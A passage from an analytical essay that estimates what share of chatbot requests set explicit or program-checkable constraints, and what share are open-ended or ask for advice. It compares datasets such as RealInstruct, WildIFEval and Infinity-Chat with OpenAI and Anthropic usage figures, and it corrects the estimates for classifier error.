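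The model marked 44% of the English, non-code requests as containing constraints. People checked a subset and found constraints in 30% of it. The paper's introduction gives 30% as the share of all real requests, which would be fair (code and other languages aside) if the subset was a random sample of the requests that reached the model. But the checkers' guidelines describe the task as reviewing instructions that "the language model marked as containing constraints". If the checkers saw only those, they confirmed 30% of the requests the model marked, which implies a confirmed share of about 13% (0.44 × 0.30) of all English, non-code requests.

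On that second reading, 13% is too low, because nobody checked the 56% of requests the model rejected. If one in ten of those contained a constraint, the total would be about 19%. The checkers also had to reject requests with harmful content or personal information, even if they set constraints, and it isn't clear whether the 30% leaves those out. On either reading, the model flagged too many requests. Even if the 30% refers to all requests, it flagged 44 of every 100 and was wrong about at least 14 of them.

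Other choices also affect the estimate:

| Choice | Likely effect on the share with constraints |
|---|---|
| Using conversations that people chose to post | Too high, if people post their more elaborate prompts |
| Dropping other languages | Unknown |
| Dropping conversations that involve code | Too high, unless requests for code count as constrained |
| Reading only the first message | Too high as a share of messages, too low as a share of conversations |
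| Rejecting requests that need more context | Too low |
| Counting content to cover as a constraint | Much higher than a count of lengths, formats and tones |

Leaving out code matters little for ChatGPT, where programming was 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study. If none of those messages set constraints, including them would lower the 30% figure to about 29%. The effect would be larger for Claude.

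The rule about context is stricter than it sounds. One of the worked examples given to the model is a request for help with a *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure for five players, set in a particular fantasy world, in which the chatbot must ask questions before it answers. The correct label is "No" because of those questions, although most people would find several conditions in the request. The model and the checkers also followed different rules. Another worked example, labelled "Yes", asks for a table comparing websites and includes a web address, but the checkers' guidelines require them to reject requests that refer to a web address.

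Counting content as a constraint probably affects the figure most. One user wanted an executive summary for a grant proposal and mentioned that the project would last 12 months and employ three part-time researchers. RealInstruct counts mentioning each detail as a separate constraint, though someone else might call both background. In a request to plan a television series about a young band, it also counts the fact that the parents don't know about the tour. A count limited to length, format, tone and similar conditions would be well below 30%, but RealInstruct doesn't show how far below.

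### What the constraints ask for

The 302 prompts in the human-checked part of RealInstruct contain 1,055 constraints, an average of 3.5 per prompt, compared with 1.4 in IFEval. GPT-4 split each prompt into its task and constraints, and the researchers corrected or rewrote the result for 42.4% of the prompts. They sorted the constraints by hand into 22 groups. The table shows the nine largest groups and the group for the language of the answer.

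| Type of constraint | Share of constraints | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various others | 28.8% | Divide the story into parts to keep up the suspense | Mostly a person or a model |
| Include something specific | 26.4% | Cover water safety | Mostly a person or a model |
| Do something for each item | 6.4% | Three dishes for each restaurant | Partly a program |
| Tone or style | 5.9% | Write as Taylor Swift would | A person or a model |
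| Leave something out | 5.3% | No hashtags | Sometimes a program |
| Include details | 4.5% | Add more elaboration | A person or a model |
| Format | 3.7% | JSON | A program |
| Number of items | 3.2% | Ten slides | A program |
| Number of words | 2.7% | 100 to 150 words | A program |
| Language of the answer | 1.7% | Canadian English | A program, except for dialects |

The last column is a rough judgement based on the examples. Constraints on format, number of items and number of words make up 9.6% of all constraints. Adding those on language, and all those on what to leave out or what to do for each item, brings the total to 23%. The share that a program could check is probably between these two figures, unless the first two rows contain many required keywords.

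The figure of 6.3% for constraints that match one of IFEval's 25 types is therefore too low to use as the share that a program could check. IFEval has a type for the number of bullet points, for instance, but none for the number of slides. Another example comes from a user who asked for a mean, funny Twitter post promoting AI, with a holiday theme and no hashtags. A program can check the last condition by looking for a # sign followed by a letter, but IFEval has no type for hashtags, though its type for forbidden words could perhaps be stretched to fit. (GPT-4 and the three other models that Ferraz and colleagues tried all put hashtags in the post.)

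Eleven of IFEval's constraint types never occur in RealInstruct. They must be rare in prompts like these, but may still occur. A type that made up 0.3% of constraints would be missing from a random sample of 1,055 about one time in 25.

The 6.3% is a share of constraints, not of requests. It amounts to about 66 constraints, which would affect 22% of the 302 prompts if each were in a different prompt.

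The number of constraints per prompt depends on how finely you divide the prompt. To produce training data, *ULTRAIF* (An, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split ShareGPT prompts in a similar way. It identifies three constraints in the example "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books": the tone, the number of books and the requirement that they be Chinese. A program can count the books and a judge has to assess the tone, but "Chinese books" could just as well be the topic rather than a constraint. The prompt asks for a recommendation, so OpenAI would probably label it Asking rather than Doing.

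### Why larger collections don't give a rate

Two larger collections start from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public set of a million chats with various models. Both are big enough for a precise estimate of how often prompts state constraints, but their prompts or constraints were selected to make good test material, which makes it impossible to recover that frequency.

*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) took the first message of each chat and removed those that were non-English, contained code or were toxic. It put the same yes/no question as Ferraz and colleagues to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and kept the 10% of requests for which the model gave "yes" the highest probability. It would have kept 10% whether an eighth or two-thirds of all requests contained constraints, so the size of the collection doesn't measure how common constraints are.

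The resulting set has 7,523 requests, with an average of 3.25 constraints each. An ordinary constrained request may well have fewer, because the set contains the requests that most obviously had constraints. The researchers also thinned out constraints that appeared word for word more than 40 times and dropped requests with more than eight constraints.

DeepSeek-V3 sorted the constraints in *WildIFEval* into eight types. The most common were things to include or avoid and things to focus on. Content constraints also dominate in RealInstruct, but only 1.3% of its constraints are about focus. The difference in labels probably explains much of this gap, since *WildIFEval* has no "other" type and every constraint had to be put in one of the eight.

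Lior and colleagues found that requests in this collection with checkable constraints on format or structure seldom also set a tone or a role for the chatbot to play. Length limits may be a small share of constraints, but the models they tested had the most trouble with them, especially when the user wanted an exact number of words.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, went further into the conversations. They had a model read each English chat in the collection and extract the constraints from all of the user's messages, not just the first. They left out constraints on content, which they found harder to extract and less useful for a test that applies the same constraint to many tasks. They then removed near-duplicates and tried each remaining constraint on 100 tasks, with three models as judges. To stay in the pool, a constraint had to pass three tests:

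| Test | Rule | Example of what it removes |
|---|---|---|
| It fits many contexts | Every judge finds it applicable in at least 70% of the tasks | "Your answer must include a Python function definition." |
| It isn't trivial | Every judge finds that at least 70% of answers written without it break it | "Answer in proper English." |
| It isn't subjective | All judges agree on whether the answer meets it in at least 70% of the tasks | "Write a creative response." |

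The size of the final pool, 1,446 constraints from a million chats, can't be used to calculate how often people state constraints, because the pool counts each distinct constraint only once. If 500 people ask for at most 100 words and one person forbids pronouns, the pool has one entry for each of the two constraints. The tests then remove constraints for reasons unrelated to how often people use them. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a demand for snarky answers stays in the pool, while "Extract in CSV format" drops out because it makes no sense for most of the 100 tasks, even though CSV is common in office work and easy for a program to check.

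### The instruction-following tag on Chatbot Arena

More recent prompts come from Chatbot Arena, where a user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. LMArena, the company behind the site, uses a language model to tag prompts by kind. According to its report *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, 21% of prompts collected between April and July 2025 were tagged "instruction following". The figure includes code and more than 100 languages, and each voting session counts once, regardless of length.

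The tag has a different meaning from "explicit constraint". Li, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena Categories* that the labelling model checks each prompt for clear instructions, specific format or structure requirements, and unusual or challenging features that would test how precisely a model follows directions. A request for three paragraphs about dogs, with exactly five adjectives in each and a bulleted list of three care tips at the end, qualifies, but "Write about dogs" doesn't. "In under 100 words" might not be challenging enough on its own, although it is a typical verifiable constraint.

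The tag also covers some prompts that set hardly any conditions on the form of the answer. In one of the five examples from Li and colleagues, the user asks for a simulation of 1,000 games of *Magic: The Gathering*, with statistics and charts. The task is long and detailed but sets no length or layout for the answer. In the other four, a program could check at least part of what the user wants, such as ten natural numbers of which at least one is prime, at least six are odd and at least two are powers of 2.

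The percentage also depends heavily on which model labels the prompts. In 2025 LMArena replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3 as its labelling model. It tested both against labels from four stronger models, counting a prompt as instruction following if at least two of the four labelled it that way.

| Labelling model | Share of its tags that were correct | Share of true cases that it tagged |
|---|---|---|
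| Llama 3 70B (old) | 56.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (new) | 88.6% | 69.8% |

For every 100 true cases in the test, the old model tagged about 157 prompts (88.6 / 0.566) and the new one about 79 (69.8 / 0.886), so changing the model halved the count on the same prompts. If the new model misses as many cases in everyday use as in the test, the true share is about 27% rather than 21%. LMArena attributes a sharp fall in the tag's share largely to the change of model. Before the change, Li and colleagues had reported that the share had been rising since the site opened in April 2023.

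The Arena tag's share, 21% or 27%, is within the range from RealInstruct, but this is weak support for either number. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because RealInstruct counts a "fun twist" as a constraint and leaves out code, while the Arena tag puts more weight on precise requirements and includes code.

### Whose prompts these are

Many people use Chatbot Arena to compare models, so some of their prompts are tests rather than requests for something they need. The list of natural numbers is probably one of these tests. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, describes the people who submit prompts there as "a large community of model enthusiasts". These users are also unusually technical. By November 22, 2026, the site, now called Arena, had counted 9.2 million text votes, and about a third of them (3.1 million) were in its category for software and IT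 services (Arena, 2026). By comparison, Technical Help made up 4.6% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026.

People who test models probably set more constraints than ordinary users do, because a constraint makes it easy to see which answer is better. Lior and colleagues also noticed that some of the requests with the most constraints were attempts to trick a model into saying something it shouldn't. A collection like this exaggerates both how common constraints are and how many a typical request contains.

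ShareGPT has a different bias, because people posted only the conversations they thought worth sharing. Some of its prompts also seem typical of early 2023. One asks for an email with "high complexity and burstiness", and another asks for text that will pass a test for AI writing. A third tells ChatGPT to act as a creative director and ends with "My first suggestion request is" and the actual request, which suggests that the user filled in a template. Templates like this contain many constraints, so a few popular ones could noticeably raise the rate of explicit constraints.

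It is harder to say how the rate has changed since then. Writing's share of ChatGPT messages has fallen, Expressing's seems to have risen, and users can now save standing preferences instead of typing them each time. These changes would all lower the share of messages with a stated constraint, but people may have learned to ask for more as models got better at following instructions. None of these collections can settle the question, because no one has applied the same definition and labelling model to both 2023 and 2026 prompts.

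### Constraints in later messages

RealInstruct and *WildIFEval* include only first messages, so they miss constraints that users add later, such as "no more than 300 words" after seeing a draft of a cover letter. On Chatbot Arena, only about 18% of conversations had more than one turn before the first vote, so later messages up to that point could add at most about 18 percentage points to the share of conversations with a constraint. They could add much more on Claude, where people often work on a blog post or an article over many exchanges.

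Xu and colleagues write that users often add constraints at different turns and that requests "routinely carry constraints" on format, length, style or wording. Both claims are plausible, but *COMPLEXIF* can't show how often either happens. To build the test, the researchers had a model strip the output requirements from existing requests. For the part of the test that programs check, they then added constraints from IFBench, always putting the first in the opening message and any others in later ones. The number and position of those constraints therefore reflect the test's design, not users' habits.

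Models sometimes break a constraint set in an earlier message. Canaverde and colleagues simulated conversations of 50 turns with a single constraint in the first message, and the models' average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of length in conversations of 4 to 10 turns. Both results could hold if the decline takes more than ten turns to appear, though the tests also differ in other ways. Counting a constraint only in the message where it is stated may therefore matter little for short chats but more for long editing sessions, where a model is more likely to break it.

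## How much use is advice or has no single right answer

Requests with no single right answer are very common, but few of them ask for personal advice. In spring 2026, about 6% of Claude conversations, counting one conversation per user, asked what the user should do in their own life. In early 2025, 44% of Claude conversations called for judgement, and about 70% of the short queries in one public collection had several good answers. These percentages differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Like OpenAI's topic shares, they don't show how many requests set constraints.

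### Advice, explanations, facts and open-ended requests

People often lump together four kinds of request that differ in how many good answers they have. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's labelling prompts.

| Kind of request | Example | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a decision | "What should I look for when choosing a health plan during open enrollment?" | Usually several, depending on the person |
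| Explanation or teaching | "How do black holes work?" | Many wordings, but the same facts |
| Factual question | "Who was president after Lincoln?" | One (Andrew Johnson) |
| Creative or other open-ended request | "Write a poem about the sunset." | Any number |

Good explanations of black holes can differ in length and in whether they use equations, but they agree on the physics. Two excellent poems about a sunset may have nothing in common but their subject. Requests for advice only sometimes have a single right answer. The best health plan depends on the user's health, income and attitude to risk, so two people can sensibly choose different ones. But if two plans offer the same cover and the same doctors, the cheaper one is better.

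OpenAI's Asking label covers both the question about Lincoln and the question about health plans, so the 49% of messages labeled Asking in the 2025 study is not the share that sought advice. It is also not the share of open-ended requests, because asking for a poem is labeled Doing.

Practical Guidance, at 28% of messages, is just as mixed. Its examples include requests about black holes, names for a new coffee shop and a skincare routine for oily skin, but also "How do I turn off my screensaver?", which has a definite answer for any given computer. Chatterji and colleagues classify a request for Boston Marathon qualifying times as Seeking Information, and a request for a workout plan that fits the runner's goals and fitness as Practical Guidance. But "What's the best streaming service?" is also Seeking Information, although people can reasonably disagree about the answer. No combination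 of OpenAI's topics gives the share of open-ended requests.

### Queries with several good answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured open-endedness directly in *Artificial Hivemind*. From WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, they kept the 37,426 queries that were in English, non-toxic, addressed to GPT-4 and between 15 and 200 characters long. GPT-4o then classified each query by whether it was meaningful, whether it was just a greeting or a question about the model, and whether it had a single best answer or several equally valid ones.

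The model classified 26,070 queries (70%) as open-ended and 8,817 (24%) as closed. The other 7% were presumably greetings, gibberish and questions about the model. The open-ended queries became the Infinity-Chat dataset.

Three people then checked each of 100 queries labeled open-ended, and a majority agreed with the label for 89 of them. If that rate holds for the whole group, the open-ended share falls from 70% to 62%, though some queries in the closed group may also be open-ended. The checkers also estimated how many reasonable answers each query had. About 19% of their ratings were "fewer than 3" and 35% were "more than 20", so the group ranges from nearly closed questions to requests with many reasonable answers.

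The length limit excludes many ordinary requests. A query of 200 characters has about 35 words, which is enough to ask for a joke but not to paste in a contract or a draft essay, so most editing and data extraction is missing. This could make the share too high or too low, because GPT-4o labels some writing tasks open-ended and others closed. It labels a request for an email to arrange a catch-up with a business contact as open-ended, but a request for an email to Kathy as closed. The difference is apparently that the second user has already specified enough of the content: thanks for the quick reply, the invoice has arrived, the paperwork is under way, and more news will follow.

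GPT-4o also sorted the open-ended queries into categories, and a query could belong to several. These are some of them:

| Category | Share of open-ended queries |
|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% |
| Concept explanations | 23.6% |
| Skill development | 23.5% |
| Problem solving | 19.3% |
| Brainstorming | 15.2% |
| Recommendations | 11.0% |
| Personal advice | 4.1% |
| Decision support | 2.2% |

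Personal advice and decision support together make up at most 6.3% of the open-ended queries, or about 4% of all 37,426 queries. Recommendations and problem solving also include advice in a looser sense, such as which second-hand laptop to buy for learning Python. People agreed with only about 75% of the category labels, so the smaller shares are rough. Even so, far more of the open-ended queries were for creative writing than for help with a decision.

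Jiang and colleagues mainly used the dataset to argue that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, dispute some of the evidence, including the claim that models' metaphors about time fall into just two clusters. The dispute is about the answers, so it doesn't affect the count of open-ended queries.

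### Conversations that call for judgement

Anthropic has a comparable figure for Claude, produced as a step in a study of something else. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, wanted to know which values Claude expresses, such as honesty or thoroughness, and first had to remove conversations where values would hardly come up. They started with 700,000 random conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude in February 2025. A small model rated how much subjective judgement each one required of Claude, on a scale with four levels:

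| Level | Examples from the instructions |
|---|---|
| 1. Purely objective | The capital of France, whether an SQL query is correct |
| 2. Mostly objective | How photosynthesis works, debugging a function |
| 3. Mostly subjective | A two-week itinerary for Italy, a marketing strategy |
| 4. Purely subjective | Whether to change careers or become a vegetarian |

Huang and colleagues kept levels 3 and 4, which came to 308,210 conversations, or 44.0%. In two samples taken shortly afterwards, one of 1.5 million conversations and one of 700,000 with a newer model, the share was about 43%. But among nearly 15,000 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an older model, it was 62%. The share can evidently vary a lot between groups of users, even for the same chatbot.

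Reviewers checked the model's ratings of 90 conversations that users had sent in as feedback. For 97.8% of them, the model was right about whether the conversation belonged at level 2 or below or at level 3 or above. People may be more likely to send feedback on unusual conversations, but the error would have to be much larger to change the overall result.

The "subjective" category is much broader than advice. The 44% includes software questions, such as how to structure an application, because the answer depends on the project's needs. It also includes creative work such as writing science fiction, which Huang and colleagues found among the subjective conversations.

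### Personal guidance and emotional support

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counted a much narrower category, conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs. These made up 2.9% of the total, and most were about personal growth or getting on with other people. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

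Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports a sample of 4,459,238 conversations from April 6 to 18, 2025. A model first set aside those that mainly produced content, such as stories, work documents and cover letters, then sorted the rest into counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, two kinds of role play, and "other". That left 131,484 conversations. The 2.9% is their share of the full sample, including the conversations the model had set aside.

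The instructions exclude business, marketing and technical advice, as well as sports coaching. Anthropic also deliberately left out requests for medical information. The count might therefore include a user who asks which job offer to accept, but not one who asks how to price a product. The category is also so small that if the model had wrongly included just 1% of the other conversations, a third of the category would be errors.

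Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a definition closer to the ordinary meaning of advice. It counts conversations in which people ask what they should do in their personal lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?", and excludes requests for facts or general opinions. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

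Anthropic drew a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Of these, 37,657 (5.9%) asked for guidance. The filter gives heavy users no more weight than occasional ones, so if heavy users mostly use Claude for work, guidance makes up less than 5.9% of all conversations. The share would be 3.8% if none of the conversations Anthropic filtered out had asked for guidance.

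The share was higher in Anthropic's June 2026 data, where guidance was the main output of 11% of conversations. That category describes what Claude produced, so it can include advice about work and answers to people who hadn't asked what to do.

Some of these guidance conversations, such as those about medication doses and infant care, leave little room for different answers, and a creative answer could be dangerous. Personal guidance therefore can't all be counted as open-ended use.

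### Why the shares run from 3% to 70%

The table classifies the same requests under each of the four studies' definitions to show how the definitions change the result. It uses "probably" where a study has no matching example or clear rule.

| Request | Emotional support | Personal guidance | Calls for judgement | Several good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the capital of France?" | No | No | No | No |
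| "Explain how photosynthesis works" | No | No | No | Probably |
| "Write a poem about the sunset" | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| "Develop a marketing strategy" | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| "Design a workout routine for my goals" | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| "Should I change careers?" | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| **Published share** | **2.9%** | **5.9%** | **44%** | **70%** |

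The two broad measures differ partly because they classify explanations differently. Huang and colleagues treat an explanation of photosynthesis as mostly objective because the facts don't depend on the user. Jiang and colleagues count many explanations as open-ended, including one on the benefits of hardwood flooring. Removing every query labeled concept explanation would lower their open-ended share from 70% to 53%, but this removes too many, because some of those queries also belong to other open-ended categories.

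The rest of the gap could come from differences between the samples. Claude's users often ask for help with code, and many coding questions have answers that either work or don't. Infinity-Chat's length limit excludes queries that contain a long program. Its queries also date from 2023 and 2024.

Both broad studies also make the model classify borderline cases one way or the other. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model will judge every conversation if the question requires it to. In its invented example, a model asked about each user's attitude to running might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is done sitting down. "Is this subjective?" is a much more sensible question to ask of any conversation, but a model that can't answer "unclear" still has to answer yes or no in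 doubtful cases.

If a request is open-ended when many different answers would serve it well, most explanations of settled facts don't count. That makes 44% a better estimate of the open-ended share than 70%. The 44% figure is for Claude in early 2025, and nobody has published the same measure for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which has less coding and more small talk.

### Constraints in requests for advice

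Open-ended requests often come with conditions, including some that a program can check. Jiang and colleagues give 54 examples of open-ended queries, and 12 of them limit the answer's length in characters, letters, words, sentences or lines. One asks for a 30-word essay on global warming, and another for an essay on the Roman Empire of at most 100 words. The examples lean towards very short answers, so 12 in 54 isn't an estimate of the share in real traffic.

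Conditions in requests for advice are more often about content, as in these queries from the same collection:

| Request | Condition | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A three-day plan for Osaka, with a flight at 7pm on the last day | Three days | A program |
| | Leaves time to catch the flight | Someone who knows the route to the airport |
| The best way to invest €60,000 | The sum | A person or a model |
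| Whether to buy new Zara sneakers or used Adidas ones | One of two options | A program |
| A strategy to double €1,000 in a month | The goal and the deadline | A person or a model |

The sneaker question has only two possible answers, so a program can easily check that the reply picks one of them, but not whether the choice suits the user. Good advice on the last request would probably reject the condition, because no safe strategy doubles money in a month. An answer that respects the deadline might recommend something close to gambling. This may be why Ferraz and colleagues labelled a similar request, to turn $100 into more money quickly, as having no constraints.

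Constraints are also harder to separate from background in requests for advice than in requests for writing. "Plan a week of vegetarian meals" contains a constraint. "I'm a vegetarian. What should I eat this week?" gives the same information as a fact about the user, so someone counting strictly might classify it as context, even though a chicken recipe would be equally unsuitable for both users. Such cases are probably common, because people asking for advice often describe their situation.

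None of these four studies counts constraints. The closest measure comes from Huang and colleagues, who had a model extract values from what users said outright. About 45% of the subjective conversations contained at least one value, and the common ones included clarity, directness and simplicity. That 45% isn't a constraint rate, because someone who writes "keep it simple", which is a judged constraint, and someone who says they want a simpler life might both be listed as valuing simplicity.

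### What a meal plan has to satisfy

The request for "a vegetarian meal plan under $50 a week" states just two conditions, a diet and a budget. Checking the answer properly involves quite a few more:

| Condition | Did the user state it? | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The listed prices add up to less than $50 | Yes | A program |
| The shopping really costs less than $50 | Yes | Someone with current prices |
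| Everything is vegetarian | Yes | A person or a model |
| The plan covers seven days | Perhaps | A program |
| There is enough food for everyone eating | No | Someone who knows the household |
| Nobody is allergic to anything in it | No | Someone who knows the household |
| The user has the time and equipment to cook it | No | The user |
| The meals aren't all the same | No | Mostly a person or a model |

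Even if every price is right, a $50 budget could apply to the value of the food eaten or to the total bill. Suppose the plan uses $44 of ingredients, including $1 of olive oil and $1 of spices. If the shop sells the oil only in a $9 bottle and the spices for $6, the bill is $57 (44 − 2 + 15), which is over budget. A user with exactly $50 cares about the bill, while one with a full spice rack may not.

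The diet is also ambiguous. Traditional Parmesan contains rennet from calves' stomachs, which some vegetarians avoid and others don't mind, and the user didn't mention it. The length of the plan is uncertain too, because "$50 a week" is a rate of spending and the user may only want ideas for the next three days.

A meal plan of plain rice for seven days would meet every condition the user stated, but almost nobody would want it. The user didn't mention variety or nutrition because most people would take them for granted. A chatbot could ask, as a friend would, how many people are eating and whether anyone has allergies, but a program that checks the first reply for a seven-day plan would mark those questions as a failure.

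Sometimes a condition missing from the request matters far more than the ones in it. Anthropic points out that advice on balanced diets and workouts may suit one user who wants to lose weight but harm another with a history of disordered eating. If the second user had mentioned that history earlier in the conversation and then asked for the $50 meal plan, a count of explicit constraints in the last message would include only the diet and the budget.

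## Estimating the constraint-heavy share

A rough calculation from the direct counts suggests that about 6% of requests to a consumer chatbot contain a constraint of a type that IFEval checks. Adding up the tasks in which people seem likely to set checkable constraints gives 15% or 36%, depending on which tasks are included. These two figures count whole tasks, including many requests that set no constraint. The 6% is closer to what a developer would want to know, but it is based on old prompts, a percentage with an unclear base, and a narrow list of constraints.

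### What the formula needs

If every request belongs to exactly one kind of task, then:

**share of requests with a verifiable constraint = sum over task kinds of (share of traffic × rate of such constraints in that kind)**

Writing made up 21.4% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026. If 20% of Writing messages contained a verifiable constraint, those messages would make up about 4.3% of all ChatGPT messages (0.214 × 20%).

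The usage studies measure each kind of task's share of traffic. Nobody has published what fraction of ordinary requests for any kind of task are constraint-heavy. Without those rates, the task mix is consistent with any overall share from 0% to 100%.

In the formula, a missing rate matters more when its category makes up a larger share of messages. Practical Guidance makes up 28.1% of messages, so a ten-point error in its rate changes the total by 2.8 points. The same error for Technical Help, at 4.6% of messages, changes the total by less than half a point.

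### Two estimates from the task mix

Because the rates are missing, the simplest estimate treats some tasks as always constrained and the rest as never constrained. A narrow version counts only editing and translation, where a program can compare the answer with a text the user supplied. In the data from Chatterji and colleagues, these made up 10.6% and 4.5% of messages, or about 15% in total. A broad version counts all Writing (28.1%) and all Technical Help (7.6%), or about 36%.

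Both estimates cover the year to June 2025. With the September 2026 shares, the broad estimate falls to 26%. OpenAI hasn't updated its breakdown of the Writing category, but if editing and translation still make up the same proportion of it, the narrow estimate falls to between 11% and 12%.

The true share of requests with a verifiable constraint could be below 15% or, in principle, above 36%, because the kind of task doesn't determine whether a request sets one.

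More realistic rates lie between 0% and 100%. The table applies the formula to the September 2026 shares, using a low and a high guess for each rate. The guesses are not based on data and only show how the total changes with the rates.

| Topic | Share of messages | Guessed rate | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 28.1% | 2% to 10% | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Writing | 21.4% | 10% to 30% | 2.1 to 6.4 |
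| Seeking Information | 20.2% | 1% to 5% | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Technical Help | 4.6% | 5% to 30% | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Multimedia | 8.8% | 0% to 5% | 0 to 0.4 |
| Everything else | 16.9% | 0% to 1% | 0 to 0.2 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **3 to 12** |

About 43% of Writing messages would need a verifiable constraint for the overall share to reach 15%, with the other topics at their high guesses. Even if every Writing message had one, the overall share would be only 27%. Reaching 36% would require either many more constraints in requests for advice and facts than guessed here, or a definition that counts things like valid code and the target language of a translation.

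### An estimate from direct counts

The third estimate doesn't account for the kind of task. It uses three figures from Ferraz and colleagues: 30% of requests set constraints, those requests average 3.5 constraints each, and 6.3% of the constraints match one of IFEval's types.

A single constraint therefore has a 93.7% chance of not matching an IFEval type. If the constraints in a request are independent, the chance that none of the 3.5 matches is 0.937^3.5, or about 80%. The other 20% of constrained requests contain at least one match. Since 30% of all requests have constraints, about 6% of all requests contain a constraint of an IFEval type.

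The independence assumption is probably wrong, since someone who sets a word limit may be more likely to ask for a certain number of headings too. If matching constraints tend to occur together, they affect fewer requests. GPT-4's results in the same study give a rough idea of how much this clustering matters. GPT-4 met 91.9% of the constraints in RealInstruct, so if its failures were independent, it would have missed at least one constraint in about 26% of requests (1 − 0.919^3.5). It actually did so in 21.2%. If matching constraints cluster about as much as GPT-4's failures did, the estimate falls from 6% to 5%.

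The estimate depends much more on which constraints count as checkable and whether the 30% is a share of all requests. If it isn't, the confirmed share of constrained requests is about 13%. The table shows the calculation for both readings of the 30% and for wider definitions of "checkable".

| Constraints that count as checkable | Share of all constraints | Requests affected, if 30% have constraints | Requests affected, if 13% do |
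|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval's types | 6.3% | 6% | 3% |
| Format, number of items, number of words | 9.6% | 9% | 4% |
| The same, plus language, things to leave out and rules for each item | 23% | 18% | 8% |

The last row is too high for its definition, because a program can check only some of the constraints it adds. It also shows that the 15% from editing and translation could be about right by accident, since the two methods count different requests. The direct count includes a request for advice in three bullet points but excludes a request to make an email warmer, and the narrow task estimate does the opposite.

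All of these figures combine samples that don't match. Applying RealInstruct's rates to ChatGPT in 2026 assumes that the people who posted their chats set constraints about as often as today's users do, and that later messages in a chat set them about as often as first messages.

### When the labels are wrong

OpenAI or Anthropic could avoid the mismatch by using a classifier to find constraints in their own traffic. The published share would depend on the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of requests with a constraint that it labels correctly, and its specificity, which is the share of requests without a constraint that it labels correctly.

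The observed share includes correct labels and false alarms, so it equals sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share). Solving for the true share gives:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The table applies this to two possible observed shares, 30% from a classifier that finds any explicit constraint and 6% from one that finds only checkable constraints.

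| Observed share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 6% | 0.85 | 0.99 | 6% |
| 6% | 0.85 | 0.95 | About 1% |
| 6% | 0.85 | 0.90 | Below zero |

Even a specificity of 0.95 makes the smaller estimate unreliable. Suppose 12 of 1,000 requests set a checkable constraint. The classifier correctly flags about 10 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 988, or about 49 requests. The estimate is therefore about 6% when the true share is 1.2%. The result below zero means that the inputs can't all be right, because a classifier with a specificity of 0.90 would flag at least 10% of requests even if none set a checkable constraint.

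Estimates for rare categories are easily distorted because even a low rate of false alarms applies to nearly all of the traffic. For a common category, false alarms and missed cases come closer to cancelling out, so the 30% estimate barely changes.

The small model that Ferraz and colleagues used as a filter flagged 44% of requests. If 30% of requests actually had constraints and the model caught 85% of those, it must also have flagged 26% of the requests without constraints. With those error rates, a category that made up 6% of traffic would appear to make up about 30%.

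The 6% from the direct count doesn't need this correction, because people checked the constraints by hand. Any figure that a company produced with a classifier would need it, and the company would have to know the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on its own traffic.

### A study that would measure the share

A good study would take a random sample of all requests and assign each request several labels independently. If labellers assume that a request for a report must have a length limit, the results will only reflect that assumption.

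| Label | Question for the labeller |
|---|---|
| Kind of task | Which of OpenAI's 24 categories fits best? |
| Explicit constraint | Does the user state a condition on the answer, and in which words? |
| Checkability | Could a short program check all of the condition, part of it or none? |
| Place | Is the condition in this message, an earlier one or a standing instruction? |

Copying out the words that state the condition would reduce false alarms, because a program can confirm that those words appear in the conversation and a reader can quickly see whether they state a condition. Canaverde and colleagues took a similar approach. They had a model extract constraints from whole conversations and sorted the results into linguistic guidelines, style rules, format specifications and number limitations. A study of how often constraints occur would have to skip their later filters and count every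 repetition.

A constraint can still apply after the user stops mentioning it, so it matters to label where in the conversation each one is stated. With those labels, the study could report both the share of messages that state a constraint and the share of answers that have to meet one.

Some constraints in standing instructions apply only in certain situations. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built from instructions for AI agents, separates constraints that always apply from those that depend on a trigger. For example, a shop's chatbot might have to include a link to the returns policy whenever a customer mentions a refund. That rule accompanies every request but affects few answers, so the study should record both whether a constraint was present and whether it applied.

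Some disputes about definitions would remain, so the study could publish more than one total. Labellers could separately mark the target language of a translation, the points an essay should cover, and the requirement that code run, and readers could then include or exclude each group.

Two people should label every request independently. Ferraz and colleagues had a second person review only the requests that the first had accepted, and kept those that both accepted. This produces a clean test set, but it biases a count downwards because nobody rechecks the requests that the first person wrongly rejected.

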